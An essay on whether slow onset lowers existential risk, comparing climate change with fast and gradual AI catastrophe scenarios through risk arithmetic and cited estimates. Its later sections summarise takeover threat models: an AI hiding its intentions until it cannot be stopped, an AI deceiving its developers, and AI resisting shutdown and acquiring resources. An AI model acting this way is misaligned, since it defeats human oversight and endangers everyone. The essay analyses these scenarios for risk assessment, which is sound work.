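# Slow AI catastrophe and the argument from speed of onset

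## What the argument from speed of onset says

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Researchers compare dangers such as asteroid strikes, engineered pandemics, nuclear war, climate change and artificial intelligence (AI) partly by how quickly the harm would arrive. According to the argument from speed of onset, a danger that unfolds slowly is less likely to end in catastrophe because people have time to respond. Climate change is the standard example of a slow danger, and people who rank it below AI as a threat to human survival often give its slowness as one reason.

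Some AI catastrophes would also be slow, which complicates the comparison with climate change. In the best-known scenario, an AI system improves within days or months to the point where nobody can control it. In other scenarios, people lose control over many years as companies and governments hand tasks or decisions to AI systems, because those that hold back lose ground to competitors. If slow onset lowers the estimated risk from climate change, it would seem to lower the estimated risk in these cases too, but whether it does depends on why slow onset helps.

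### The premises

Written out in full, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People see a slow harm early, while most of the damage is still to come.
2. When people see the harm, they respond.
3. Their response can still work at the time they make it.
4. Therefore a slow harm is less likely than a fast one to end in catastrophe.

Each premise is a claim about how people and institutions behave, and each can be false while the others are true. A harm can grow for decades without anyone noticing it. People can also notice it and do nothing, or act too late.

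In debates, the argument tends to appear in a compressed form. *Why They Disagree* (2025) lists 143 chains of reasoning from debates over AI and existential risk. In one, people will build advanced AI through a gradual, human-guided process, and safety controls will develop along the way. Another goes from the observation that AI progress is narrow and gradual to the conclusion that an existential catastrophe is "not imminent or credible". That conclusion is much stronger than the three premises support, since they make a catastrophe less likely but don't establish how much less likely.

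Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct a closely related argument, which they call the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument. In this argument, a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people in almost every domain) could threaten humanity only after people had built it, given up control of the resources it needs, fully automated the economy, given it access to weapons of mass destruction, and failed to shut it down. People could intervene at each of these checkpoints, so they are able to prevent the catastrophe.

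Swoboda and colleagues put little trust in the checkpoints that come after a superintelligence exists, because it could obtain resources or access without permission. They find the earlier decision about whether to build it more promising. But refusing to build it works only if people can recognise a dangerous system in advance and will cooperate to forbid it, and the paper gives reasons to doubt both. AI models have gained abilities that their developers did not predict. And when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called in 2023 for a six-month pause in AI development, no leading laboratory joined. Neither objection is about speed, so extra years help only if people get better at recognising danger or at cooperating.

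### A hazard and a failed response

A simple product shows what the argument does to a risk estimate:

risk of catastrophe = chance that the hazard starts × chance that the response fails

Suppose a hazard has a 20% chance of starting. If people get a month's warning and their response fails 90% of the time, the risk is 0.2 × 0.9, or 18%. If they get thirty years' warning and their response fails only 10% of the time, the risk is 2%. The onset discount is the factor by which slow onset lowers the estimate, in this case one ninth.

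If the ability to respond decays over the same thirty years, so that the chance of failure stays at 80%, the risk is 16%. The onset discount is then a factor of eight ninths, which barely reduces the risk, even though the harm arrives as slowly as before.

These probabilities are invented, but real ones could follow the same pattern. Suppose each attempt at a response has a 90% chance of failing, and the attempts are independent. A month might allow one attempt, while thirty years might allow twenty-two. The chance that all twenty-two fail is 0.9 to the power of 22, or about 10%. But if people lose the means to try again after their second attempt, the chance of failure is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, no matter how many years remain. Extra time also helps little if every attempt fails for the same reason, such as one industry blocking them all, because the attempts are then not independent.

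So the benefit of slow onset comes largely from repeated tries. In *Classifying global catastrophic risks*, Avin, Wintle and colleagues (2018) similarly consider ordinary disaster management inadequate where there is "limited reaction time and no second chance". A slow harm gives people more time to react, but it does not necessarily give them a second chance.

The example kept the other factor in the product, the chance of the hazard starting, at 20%, but a longer period of danger can raise that chance. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on restraining AI development and verifying the restraint, gives the arithmetic for a hazard that recurs every month. At 1% a month, the probability of catastrophe is about 11% over one year and about 97% over thirty years. For dangers that could strike in any month of a long transition, lengthening the transition lowers the total risk only if the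 monthly hazard falls by a larger factor than the time grows.

### Where speed enters a layered defence

The two-part product leaves out a good deal of what stands between a hazard and the end of humanity. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, divide it into three layers. Prevention stops a catastrophe from happening. Response stops a catastrophe from growing to a global scale. Resilience is the ability of humanity to survive a global catastrophe and recover, for instance because some people live in isolation or have several years of stored food. Extinction requires all three layers to fail, so its probability is again a product:

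p = c × g × e

Here c is the chance that a risk gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe, g is the chance that the catastrophe becomes global, and e is the chance that the global catastrophe kills everyone or permanently prevents recovery. Halving any one of these chances also halves p. An onset discount mainly lowers g. If resilience would save humanity half the time, the risks of 18% and 2% in the earlier example become 9% and 1%, so the discount is still one ninth.

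Speed matters at the response layer because of how harm grows. An asteroid does global damage at once, so people can't respond while the damage is still small. A nuclear war can grow through one or two enormous steps, which gives few opportunities to interrupt it. An epidemic grows through many moderate steps, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues expect such "cascading" risks to give people more chances to respond. They name three properties that help a cascade get past the response anyway. It may move on an extreme timescale, it may not look like a danger, or it may make cooperation harder. Only the first concerns speed, and they add that what counts as fast depends on how fast people can respond. They also suspect that people deal badly with problems that take generations to show.

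A harm can even do more damage because it is slow to appear. A pathogen with a long incubation period spreads further before anyone notices the hazard. Something similar happens at the prevention layer when many people take part in an activity without knowing that it causes harm. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that such ignorance can last only if the damage is indirect or delayed. They give the example of asbestos, which builders used widely before anyone realised that it made people ill. Delay can therefore raise c while lowering g. If a delay doubles c, the chance that a harmful practice takes hold, from 20% to 40%, and halves g, the chance that the later response fails, from 90% to 45%, the risk stays at 18%.

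The layers themselves can also change. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues observe that growing specialisation and global interdependence may weaken resilience gradually, without a conspicuous event. This is the decay in the 16% case. Defences can therefore weaken during the same years that count as an opportunity in the onset-speed argument.

### Extinction, disempowerment and Bostrom's whimpers

The layered model covers only extinction and excludes other permanent losses. Much of the concern about slow AI scenarios is about disempowerment, the loss of people's ability to command resources or influence outcomes, whether or not they survive. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) use the word for a loss that happens step by step as AI replaces people in the economy, culture and government. They regard permanent disempowerment of humanity as an existential catastrophe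 in its own right, and think it could also lead to extinction if people could no longer secure the basic means of life.

Definitions of existential risk differ. The review *Extinction of the human species* counts a collapse with no recovery as existential even if some people survive. Swoboda and colleagues propose to understand existential risk primarily as the risk of extinction, since most of the public debate is about extinction. This choice affects comparisons of fast and slow dangers. An analyst who counts only extinction will give a low risk estimate for slow loss of control, partly because of the definition, regardless of how much time there is to respond. The value of the resilience layer also depends on the outcome. Isolated people with stored food provide some protection against extinction, but it is hard to see how they would help a population that is alive and fed with no say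 over its future.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, was among the first to classify existential catastrophes partly by how fast they happen. In a "bang", intelligent life on Earth goes extinct in a relatively sudden disaster. In a "whimper", a posthuman civilisation, one that has developed far beyond present humanity, gradually but irrevocably loses almost everything that people value. The other two classes are a "crunch", which leaves humans alive but permanently unable to develop further, and a "shriek", a posthuman future that realises only a very small part of what was possible and desirable. The slow AI scenarios that worry people today are gradual, like a whimper, but those that leave ordinary humans alive but powerless may fit the definition of a crunch better.

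Bostrom sometimes uses the onset-speed argument himself. He hopes technology would counteract runaway global warming before it became truly dangerous, and he dismisses a decline in human intelligence through natural selection because other developments would overtake such a slow process. He is more careful about whimpers. One of his two main examples is a future in which evolutionary competition erodes what people value. He writes that this might take a relatively long time to play out, but that near-term choices may determine whether it happens, because the process could prove "difficult or impossible to halt" once it is under way, and the only feasible way to avoid it may be to prevent it from starting.

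His other main example is conquest by an extraterrestrial civilisation in the distant future, which would also be slow. He is content to leave that danger to future generations, since nobody can do anything about it now. He treats the two dangers in opposite ways because the decisive choices about them come at different times.

### The point of no return and usable time

An outcome's point of no return is the moment after which people can no longer prevent it, and that moment can pass before the harm is visible. In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues that the date that matters for planning is the day people working to reduce AI risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly. That day might come years before obvious milestones such as the deployment of a superhuman AI or a doubling of the world's output within four years.

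Usable time is therefore a better measure of how long people have to act than the total length of a catastrophe. It is the time between a clear warning and the point of no return, minus the time an effective response takes. By this measure, a slow danger that gives thirty years' warning but needs a thirty-five-year response is worse than a fast one that gives a month's warning and needs a week's response. The slow danger has a usable time of minus five years, while the fast one has about three weeks.

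Climate scientists have published a close parallel. Lenton, Rockström and colleagues (2019), in *Climate tipping points*, define an emergency as the product of risk and urgency:

E = p × D × τ / T

Risk is the probability p of a bad outcome times the damage D. Urgency is the reaction time τ divided by T, the time left to intervene. When τ is greater than T, in their words, "we have lost control". Usable time compares the same two quantities by subtracting τ from T, counting from a clear warning.

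Preparation can shorten the time needed to react. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes an intervention as a sequence in which people detect a problem, understand it, decide what to do and act. The steps can overlap. An automatic limit can stop a process when a warning signal appears, before anyone understands what went wrong, and some safeguards block a hazardous action without having to detect a problem first. But where people have to recognise the danger first, late detection can make an otherwise effective measure useless.

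### How slow is a slow takeoff?

In arguments about AI, "speed" usually means the speed of takeoff, the passage from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts days to months, while a slow one lasts years or decades and has large economic effects along the way. Other writers define these terms differently. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, compares two influential versions. In 2014 Bostrom used "fast" for minutes to days, "moderate" for months to years, and "slow" for decades to centuries. In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano called a takeoff slow if the economy doubles in four years before it first doubles in one.

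Christiano's slow takeoff would still be extremely rapid by historical standards, so "slow" in this debate can mean far faster than climate change. *Agreements Have a Clock* cites a current estimate that falls between the categories. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that progress at full speed would take 18 months to get from a model that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every domain.

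Sarma and colleagues report a case for a gradual takeoff that closely matches the onset-speed argument. A gradual takeoff would give people "time to observe progress, develop safety measures, and adapt governance". They add that capabilities could rise quickly inside a laboratory while the rest of the economy changes little, which would limit what outside observers could see. A government watching from outside might not get a clear warning until late in the takeoff, however long the takeoff lasted.

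Takeoff speed is also distinct from an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI improves AI and progress accelerates. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* summarizes Christiano as expecting such an explosion, but with the economy doubling about once a year on the way. The economist Robin Hanson expects no explosion, but he does expect the economy to double every few weeks or months. The speed of takeoff also doesn't determine the speed of a catastrophe. A sudden disaster could happen in the eighth year of a gradual transition, and humans could slowly lose control after a takeoff that lasted only weeks.

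### Four questions about any slow danger

Whether a particular danger deserves an onset discount, and how large a one, depends on the answers to four questions:

1. How long is it from clear warning to the point of no return?
2. Who could respond?
3. Does their ability to respond hold or shrink as the harm grows?
4. Can people reverse the harm?

The length of the warning has to be measured from when the people who would act accept that there is a danger, so early signs that experts still dispute do not count. Swoboda and colleagues expect consensus on whether a given AI model is dangerous to be "difficult at best".

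A body responsible for responding may exist but have little reason to act. Avin and colleagues cite the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011 as an example. The Japanese authorities that supervised the nuclear industry were also supposed to promote it, and staff moved back and forth between the industry and its regulator.

The 2% and 16% cases differed in whether the ability to respond held or shrank, and slow AI scenarios probably differ most from one another in the same way. Kulveit and colleagues consider the objection that people would notice a gradual loss of influence and coordinate to stop it. They reply that companies that profit from replacing people could use their growing wealth to shape policy and public opinion, and so weaken the means people would use to resist.

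A catastrophe has a point of no return only if humanity cannot recover from it. Bostrom classes a world war fought with conventional weapons, or a Nazi-style empire that lasts a decade, as "endurable" because humanity could eventually recover, though both would be horrible. By the same standard, a loss of control to AI that people undid after twenty years would be a grave harm but not an existential catastrophe.

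## Climate change and what slow onset has allowed

People who compare threats to human survival usually expect climate change to do enormous harm but give it a very low chance of ending humanity. *Climate change*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, makes the onset-speed argument in one clause: "gradual problems in general seem easier to adapt to". The passage is about catastrophic warming that does not kill everyone, with deaths spread over perhaps a century. 80,000 Hours thinks humanity would be more likely to recover from that than from an all-out nuclear war.

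*Summary of John Halstead's Book-Length Report on Existential Risks From Climate Change* applies the same reasoning to species loss. At the rate of loss since 1980, a mass extinction would take about 18,000 years, which leaves "plenty of time to adapt". The essay notes that this estimate excludes endangered species that have not yet died out, but still projects that the process would take thousands of years.

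### The estimates

The most detailed attempt to quantify the danger from climate change is John Halstead's report *Climate change and longtermism* (2022), written as part of the research for the book *What We Owe the Future*. It separates direct risk, such as heat or failed harvests killing everyone, from indirect risk, in which climate change helps cause another disaster such as a war between great powers. Halstead built several models of the direct risk of extinction and struggled to get it above 1 in 100,000 over all time. His best guess for the indirect risk of existential catastrophe is about 1 in 100,000, and he struggled to get it above 1 in 1,000.

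The indirect risk depends on a chain in which warming damages farming in poorer countries, the damage causes civil conflict, and the conflict draws in other states. Halstead finds some evidence for the last link, but he thinks other causes of war matter much more at plausible levels of warming. He finds it easier to imagine climate change contributing to a war between India and Pakistan than to one between the United States and China. He warns that many of the inputs to his model have essentially no research behind them.

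80,000 Hours guesses that the direct risk of extinction from climate change is below 1 in 1,000,000 and that its indirect contribution to other existential risks is about 1 in 10,000. An earlier version of its guide gave 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. In both versions the indirect figure is the direct one multiplied by a guessed factor, which rose from 10 to 100. The Indirect risk can't be inferred from a small direct risk, so the indirect figure deserves less confidence.

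In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord gives climate change about a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a century, a hundredth of the chance he gives AI. These authors' estimates cover somewhat different outcomes and periods, but none of their best guesses is above 1 in 1,000.

### A habitable planet and time to respond

These estimates are low because nobody knows a plausible way for warming to make the whole planet uninhabitable, and because people have time to adapt and to cut emissions. Only the second reason counts as an onset discount.

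The reasons to expect the Earth to stay habitable are mostly physical. According to Halstead, a runaway greenhouse effect, in which warming feeds on itself until the oceans evaporate, would need a carbon dioxide concentration of at least 3,000 parts per million. Burning about 3,000 billion tonnes of carbon, roughly the highest estimate of what people could ever extract, would produce only about 2,000 parts per million, according to 80,000 Hours. The Earth has also been 17°C hotter than today several times without triggering a runaway effect. If all the polar ice melted, the sea would rise by about 80 metres and flood fifty of the world's major cities, but most land would stay dry.

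Time matters more for how many people suffer. Tokyo sank by about four metres during the twentieth century, which 80,000 Hours cites as evidence that people can adapt to a sea that rises 40 millimetres a year. By its figures, a one-metre rise would displace around half a billion people if nobody adapted, but even a two-metre rise would displace only hundreds of thousands with flood defences and other measures.

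The scenario that worries these authors most would also leave the least time to respond. Some models suggest that above roughly 1,200 parts per million, the clouds that shade the oceans could break up and add 8°C of warming within years or decades. Total warming could reach about 13°C. Halstead thinks hundreds of millions of people might die. 80,000 Hours still expects humanity to survive, and thinks extinction would be hard to bring about even if people didn't adapt, because much of the land would remain habitable.

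A rough calculation can separate the two reasons. Halstead reports that the chance of 6°C of warming under current policies once seemed to exceed 10% and now seems well below 1%. Some of that fall came from narrower estimates of how strongly temperature responds to carbon dioxide. If cutting emissions accounts for a factor of ten, and adaptation lowers the risk by another factor of ten, the onset discount is one hundredth. Without it, Halstead's best guess for the indirect risk would rise from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000.

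The factor by which adaptation reduces the risk is a guess. If it were a hundred, the risk without any response would be 1 in 100. For direct extinction, the factor is probably close to one, since survival hardly depends on adapting. So time to respond may lower the total risk a great deal, but the estimate for climate change would probably still be low without it, because the planet stays habitable. The planet's habitability is not a reason for a low estimate of the risk from a slow AI catastrophe.

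### What governments did with the warning

Governments have known about the danger for decades. In 1965 a committee of scientists told US President Lyndon Johnson that carbon dioxide from fossil fuels could noticeably change the climate by 2000. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses the science for governments, published its first report in 1990. In 1992 most governments signed a treaty aimed at preventing dangerous interference with the climate.

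Greenhouse gas emissions grew by an average of 1.7% a year from 1990 to 2015 and have grown by 0.8% a year since 2016, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), an article on the latest annual assessment by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP). In 2025 the world emitted the equivalent of 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, over 50% more than in 1990.

Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects that fossil carbon dioxide emissions will fall by 0.4% this year, to 38.2 billion tonnes. Solar and wind power contributed to the fall, but so did the Iran conflict, which disrupted oil supplies. Total carbon dioxide emissions, which include those from deforestation and other changes in land use, still rise from 42.8 to 43.3 billion tonnes.

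Thirty-six years of IPCC warnings have not yet produced a lasting decline in annual emissions. But researchers now expect less warming than they once did. Climate Action Tracker, a research project that assesses governments' climate policies, estimated in 2015 that the policies of the time would lead to 3.6°C of warming by 2100. By 2021 its estimate had fallen to 2.7°C. The project's *Historical Progress* attributes the drop partly to national commitments and net-zero targets.

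Technology improved faster than almost anyone expected. *Summary of John Halstead's Book-Length Report on Existential Risks From Climate Change* reports that none of nearly 3,000 model projections had the cost of solar power falling by more than 6% a year between 2010 and 2020. The actual fall was 15% a year. This is good evidence for the onset-speed argument, because engineers needed years of repeated attempts and growing production to make solar power cheap and could not have done it in a month.

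Since 2021 the improvement has stalled. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) again projects 2.7°C under current policies, up slightly from 2.6°C, with advances in some countries cancelling out reversals in others. Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026) reports UNEP's estimate as 2.8°C, or 2.6°C if countries fully meet their latest pledges. UNEP lowered its current-policy estimate from 3.1°C to 2.8°C in 2025, but PBL's *UNEP Emissions Gap report 2025* (2025) attributes 0.1°C of the change to updated methods.

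In 2022, Halstead expected climate policy to strengthen, citing the US Inflation Reduction Act, a large package of support for clean energy. Climate Action Tracker now lists the United States among the countries rolling back climate action "at a staggering level". Halstead's figure for the most likely warming, 2.7°C, still matches the latest estimate. Governments have so far neither strengthened the response as he expected nor undone most of the earlier progress.

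### Why waiting costs more in a slow system

Carbon dioxide accumulates, so the temperature depends mainly on how much people have emitted in total, and that total keeps growing even when annual emissions fall slightly. Its atmospheric concentration will reach 427.7 parts per million in 2026, 54% above the pre-industrial level, despite the dip in fossil emissions. UNEP's executive summary, republished by the website Desdemona Despair as *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), estimates that every five years of emissions at current levels adds about 0.1°C to peak warming.

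Delay also makes the remaining task harder. In 2019, countries could have kept warming within 0.1°C of the Paris climate agreement's 1.5°C limit by cutting emissions by an average of 5.0% a year until 2030. They now need cuts of 5.7% a year from 2025 to 2035, and even then they can expect warming to peak at 1.7–1.8°C before it falls. In the Climate Action Tracker pathway, the cuts rise from about 4% a year before 2030 to 9% a year after 2035.

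The 1.5°C limit shows how a point of no return can pass before the harm arrives. Global Carbon Project estimates that people can emit another 150 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide before warming reaches 1.5°C. If emissions fell in a straight line from 43.3 billion tonnes a year to zero, the total would be half of 43.3 times the number of years:

150 = ½ × 43.3 × years

The decline in emissions would have to finish in about seven years to stay within the remaining budget. UNEP's fastest pathway takes 24 years, until 2050. A straight-line decline over that period would release about 520 billion tonnes. That is 370 billion more than the budget, or roughly nine years of emissions at recent rates.

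On these assumptions, countries would have had to start a 24-year decline around 2017 or 2018 to stay within 1.5°C. Climate Action Tracker expects long-term warming to cross that limit around 2030, about twelve years after the latest possible start. A slower phase-out would have had to start even earlier. The calculation is crude because it ignores changes in other greenhouse gases, and 1.5°C is a political target rather than a threshold for human survival.

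Lags in the climate add to the problem. If the concentration of carbon dioxide stayed constant, the planet would go on warming for a long time as the oceans caught up, but if people stopped emitting carbon dioxide, the concentration would slowly fall and the temperature would roughly level off. In UNEP's pathway, temperatures peak at around the time carbon dioxide emissions reach net zero. Ice responds far more slowly. Halstead gives a most likely sea-level rise of 75 centimetres this century on current policy, and 10 metres over 10,000 years.

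### The experiments on "wait and see"

In surveys from the early 2000s, most Americans believed that climate change posed serious risks but that large emissions cuts could wait until there was more evidence of harm. In *Understanding Public Complacency About Climate Change*, Sterman and Booth Sweeney (2007) tested whether a simple error about accumulation could explain this.

Researchers gave 212 graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology a short description of how greenhouse gases build up, taken from an IPCC summary. In one version of the task, atmospheric carbon dioxide rose gradually to 400 parts per million and levelled off by 2100. The students had to sketch the emissions and the removal of carbon dioxide by oceans and plants that would produce this result.

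The students needed no climate science beyond the description to do the task. The atmosphere works like a bathtub, where the water rises as long as the tap runs faster than the drain. Emissions were about twice the rate of removal at the time, so they had to fall until the two were equal for the concentration to level off. But 84% of the students drew paths that broke this rule. Nearly two thirds drew emissions permanently above removal while the concentration stayed level. Many drew an emissions curve with the same shape as the concentration curve.

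An earlier study, Sterman and Booth Sweeney's *Public Understanding of Global Warming*, found similar mistakes about temperature. Many people expected temperature to peak as soon as emissions did, and even more believed that holding emissions near their current level would stabilise the climate. Either belief makes waiting look sensible, because if the harm stops growing as soon as people act, they lose little by acting late.

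These results weaken the premise that an early warning leads to an early response. Delaying action on a slow system can look safer than it is, even to people with good technical training. But the experiments tested students' understanding, and don't show how much of the world's delay came from this mistake. Governments had advisers who understood accumulation, and the cost of cutting emissions gave them another reason to wait.

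### Slow causes and sudden thresholds

A danger can build slowly and still do its damage suddenly. *Preparing for Future Catastrophes* (2013), from the International Risk Governance Council, a foundation that studies how institutions handle risk, uses the term "slow-developing catastrophic risks" for cases where gradual changes build up in a complex system until it crosses a threshold and shifts abruptly into another state. The damage may give little reason for alarm until the shift begins, so people need to watch the underlying changes instead.

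Climate tipping points fit this description. In September 2026, UNEP warned that overshooting 1.5°C raises the risk of irreversible changes in the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets, the Amazon rainforest and the Atlantic circulation, a system of ocean currents that carries heat northward (Xinhua, *UNEP urges sustained action to cap global warming, avert climate breakdown*, 2026). An ice sheet's collapse could become unavoidable when the sea beside a distant city had barely risen. The damage would then continue for a century or more after people could no longer prevent it.

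Halstead takes several of these dangers seriously. Collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet would probably raise sea levels by around five metres over a hundred years. In models, the Atlantic circulation has a 1–5% chance of collapsing at 4°C of warming, and he thinks the true chance is probably higher. Its collapse could weaken the monsoons on which farmers in India and West Africa depend. These would be terrible disasters, but he doesn't find that they would make the world uninhabitable.

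Researchers disagree about how close some thresholds are. According to Climate Action Tracker, 1.5°C of warming combined with deforestation is already a threshold for widespread forest loss, which could turn the Amazon into something like savannah. *Summary of John Halstead's Book-Length Report on Existential Risks From Climate Change* describes worries about the Amazon as an early view that later research overturned. If Climate Action Tracker is right, the Amazon could be only years from the point of no return, even if the forest then dies slowly.

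### The dispute over extreme outcomes

The low estimates depend heavily on there being no known way for warming to end humanity. Luke Kemp and colleagues argue in *Climate Endgame* (2022) that researchers have hardly looked for one, and call the possibility that climate change causes worldwide societal collapse or eventual human extinction "dangerously underexplored". They propose a research programme on mass deaths, on chains of political and financial failure, and on how climate change would combine with other global dangers. They also worry that a damaged climate would make it harder to recover from an unrelated disaster.

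Work on ecosystems offers some support. *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction* describes evidence that abrupt ecological changes often set off others, and that larger and more complex ecosystems may collapse faster and more completely. A study that examines one tipping point at a time could miss these chain reactions.

Halstead's report from the same year defends a much lower level of concern. He argues that, given likely policy trends, warming now has less than a 1% chance of exceeding 4.4°C, and that researchers have studied warming up to that level extensively. Studies that add up the damage sector by sector estimate that 4°C of warming would cost around 5% of global output. Other methods give about 25%, but he considers them less reliable. He expects food consumption per person to be higher than today even at 4°C, because farming keeps becoming more productive.

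He also points out that high temperatures and rapid warming have not coincided with ecological disaster since the Cretaceous period began 145 million years ago. One weakness of this comparison is that current warming, though slow for governments, is very fast for forests. In one of the best-known past episodes, the temperature rose by 5°C over 3,000 to 20,000 years. Going from 1.3°C of warming in 2024 to 2.7°C in 2100 would be about eleven times faster, even if the earlier rise took only 3,000 years.

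The two sides are closer than their conclusions suggest. Halstead accepts that nobody has studied the effects of the extreme warming that cloud feedbacks could cause, and that there is little research on climate change and wars between states. Kemp and colleagues give reasons for concern but don't establish a route to extinction. The physical evidence is a fairly good reason to doubt that warming would cause extinction directly, but a weaker reason to doubt that it would cause collapse through war or political breakdown, where the low probability estimates rest mostly on judgement.

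### The four questions for climate change

Nobody has identified a point of no return for existential catastrophe that current policies would reach this century. The nearest candidate is perhaps the break-up of clouds at around 1,200 parts per million of carbon dioxide. If the concentration keeps growing by two to three parts per million a year, reaching that level would take more than 250 years. The warning time is therefore long and some usable time remains, unless researchers have missed a threshold. For narrower goals, such as staying within 1.5°C, the usable time has already run out.

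The power to respond lies mainly with national governments, which have a weak incentive to use it. A country that eliminates its emissions pays the whole cost and gets only a fraction of the benefit, as 80,000 Hours points out. Over the past decade 63 countries cut their emissions by a combined 1.8 billion tonnes a year, while 124 others increased theirs by 7.2 billion, according to the UNEP summary on Desdemona Despair. Cheap clean technology partly solves this problem, because a country that installs solar panels to save money also cuts emissions.

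Societies have mostly kept their ability to respond to climate change, and in some ways it has grown. Halstead expects income per person to rise by several hundred percent by the end of the century despite the damage, which would pay for a lot of flood defences and air conditioning. Many poorer countries may not share in this growth, and some could end up worse off than today. 80,000 Hours expects climate change to make international cooperation harder. Still, warming doesn't take away a government's power to tax, regulate or build, so a country that fails to act in one decade can usually still act in the next.

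People can reverse part of the harm. For around a 50% chance of bringing warming back to 1.5°C by 2100, they would have to remove roughly 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air, which is more than seven years of current emissions. The Global Carbon Project estimates that new removal technologies currently offset less than 30 minutes' worth of the world's fossil emissions each year. Even if the temperature came back down, extinct species and collapsed ice sheets would not return on any timescale that matters to the people who lost them.

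## An intelligence explosion within months

The AI scenario that differs most from climate change is an intelligence explosion that is over within months. The British mathematician I. J. Good described the mechanism in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpasses anyone at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

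Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubted that a self-improving AI would be docile. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), he compares such an AI with the first nuclear reactor, where a tiny change determined whether the chain reaction died out or grew. If each improvement an AI makes to itself leads to an average of 0.9994 further improvements, the process dies out. If the average is 1.0006, the process keeps growing, although an observer would have seen almost no difference between the two systems beforehand.

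Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) turns this into a sequence:

1. Researchers build an AI that still depends on them for most of its improvement.
2. The AI becomes better at designing AI than they are, and its improvements start to feed on one another.
3. It plans how to achieve its goals and hides the plan, behaving well for as long as people could still stop it.
4. Once it is strong enough, it acts openly, and people can no longer stop it.

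This could end in extinction even if the AI doesn't hate anyone. Bostrom argues that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal, and that most goals give it a reason to acquire resources and avoid being switched off.

*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Kokotajlo and four co-authors, gives dates for the sequence. A fictional American company uses its AI systems to speed up its own research, at first by 50%. By March 2027 it is running 200,000 copies of a superhuman programmer, and its algorithms improve at four times the normal pace. By September a better system makes a year of progress every week. The company's researchers then find evidence that this system has been deceiving them, and a small committee has to decide whether to stop using it. In one of the two endings, the committee decides to keep using it. The AI's successors gain influence over the economy and the military, and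 in 2030 they kill almost everyone with biological weapons.

Even in this fast scenario, the deaths come more than two years after the decision that made them hard to prevent. Only the period in which people could have changed the outcome is short.

### What speed adds to the danger

A fast takeoff shortens the warning. Bostrom thinks people might notice nothing unusual until they had already lost. But in his scenario they lack warning partly because the AI hides its intentions, which doesn't depend on speed. An AI that behaves well because it is too weak to win could keep doing so for ten years.

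Speed also removes the chance to try again, since a month might leave time for only one response. But a failed response is final partly because the AI can by then prevent correction, and a slow takeoff could also produce an AI that powerful.

Speed affects the gap between competitors more directly. Suppose one company is three months ahead of another. If AI makes the leader's research fifty times faster, its three-month lead amounts to more than twelve years of progress at the ordinary pace. Bostrom worries that a project in this position could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to let it dominate the world. In a slower takeoff, several developers would probably have systems of similar ability, and people could use some of them to check or restrain the others.

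### The feedback condition

Good overstated the case when he wrote that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that this may not happen if ideas become harder to find or some other input runs short.

More capable AI does more research, which speeds up progress. But researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first, so each further improvement takes more work. Progress accelerates if each doubling of research input yields more than one doubling of AI capability, and slows if it yields less than one.

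As a simple example, suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computers, and AI that is twice as capable does twice as much research per month. The first doubling of capability takes 12 months. The table shows how many months each later doubling takes, depending on how much harder it is than the one before.

| Work needed for each new doubling | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
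| 1.5 times the last | 12 | 9 | 6.8 | 5.1 |
| 2 times the last | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 3 times the last | 12 | 18 | 27 | 40.5 |

In the first row, each doubling of research input yields about 1.7 doublings of capability. The time between capability doublings shrinks so quickly that, in theory, an unlimited number of them fits into 48 months. In the last row, each doubling of input yields only about 0.6 doublings of capability, and progress slows even though the researchers keep getting better.

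Meeting the condition is not enough for a takeoff within months. Even if discoveries did not get harder, the series would take 24 months if the first doubling took 12. If the first doubling took one month, the series in the top row would take four months. So the fast scenario needs both strong feedback and a pace that is already very high when the feedback takes over.

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure how close the real process is. They multiply three quantities, and progress sustains its own acceleration if the product is above 1:

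return to research × effect of AI capability on research × effect of better algorithms on capability > 1

They put the first at about 1 and the third at about 6.5, measuring capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The second therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means one more point on the index has to make AI research roughly 15% more productive.

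Models from the AI company Anthropic had gained about 16 points since early 2025, and its engineers reported working four times as fast with AI. The sixteenth root of 4 is about 1.09, so each point brought a speed gain of around 9%. That is below the threshold, and Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure was probably too high. They also think the gain per point is rising, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

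### Bottlenecks

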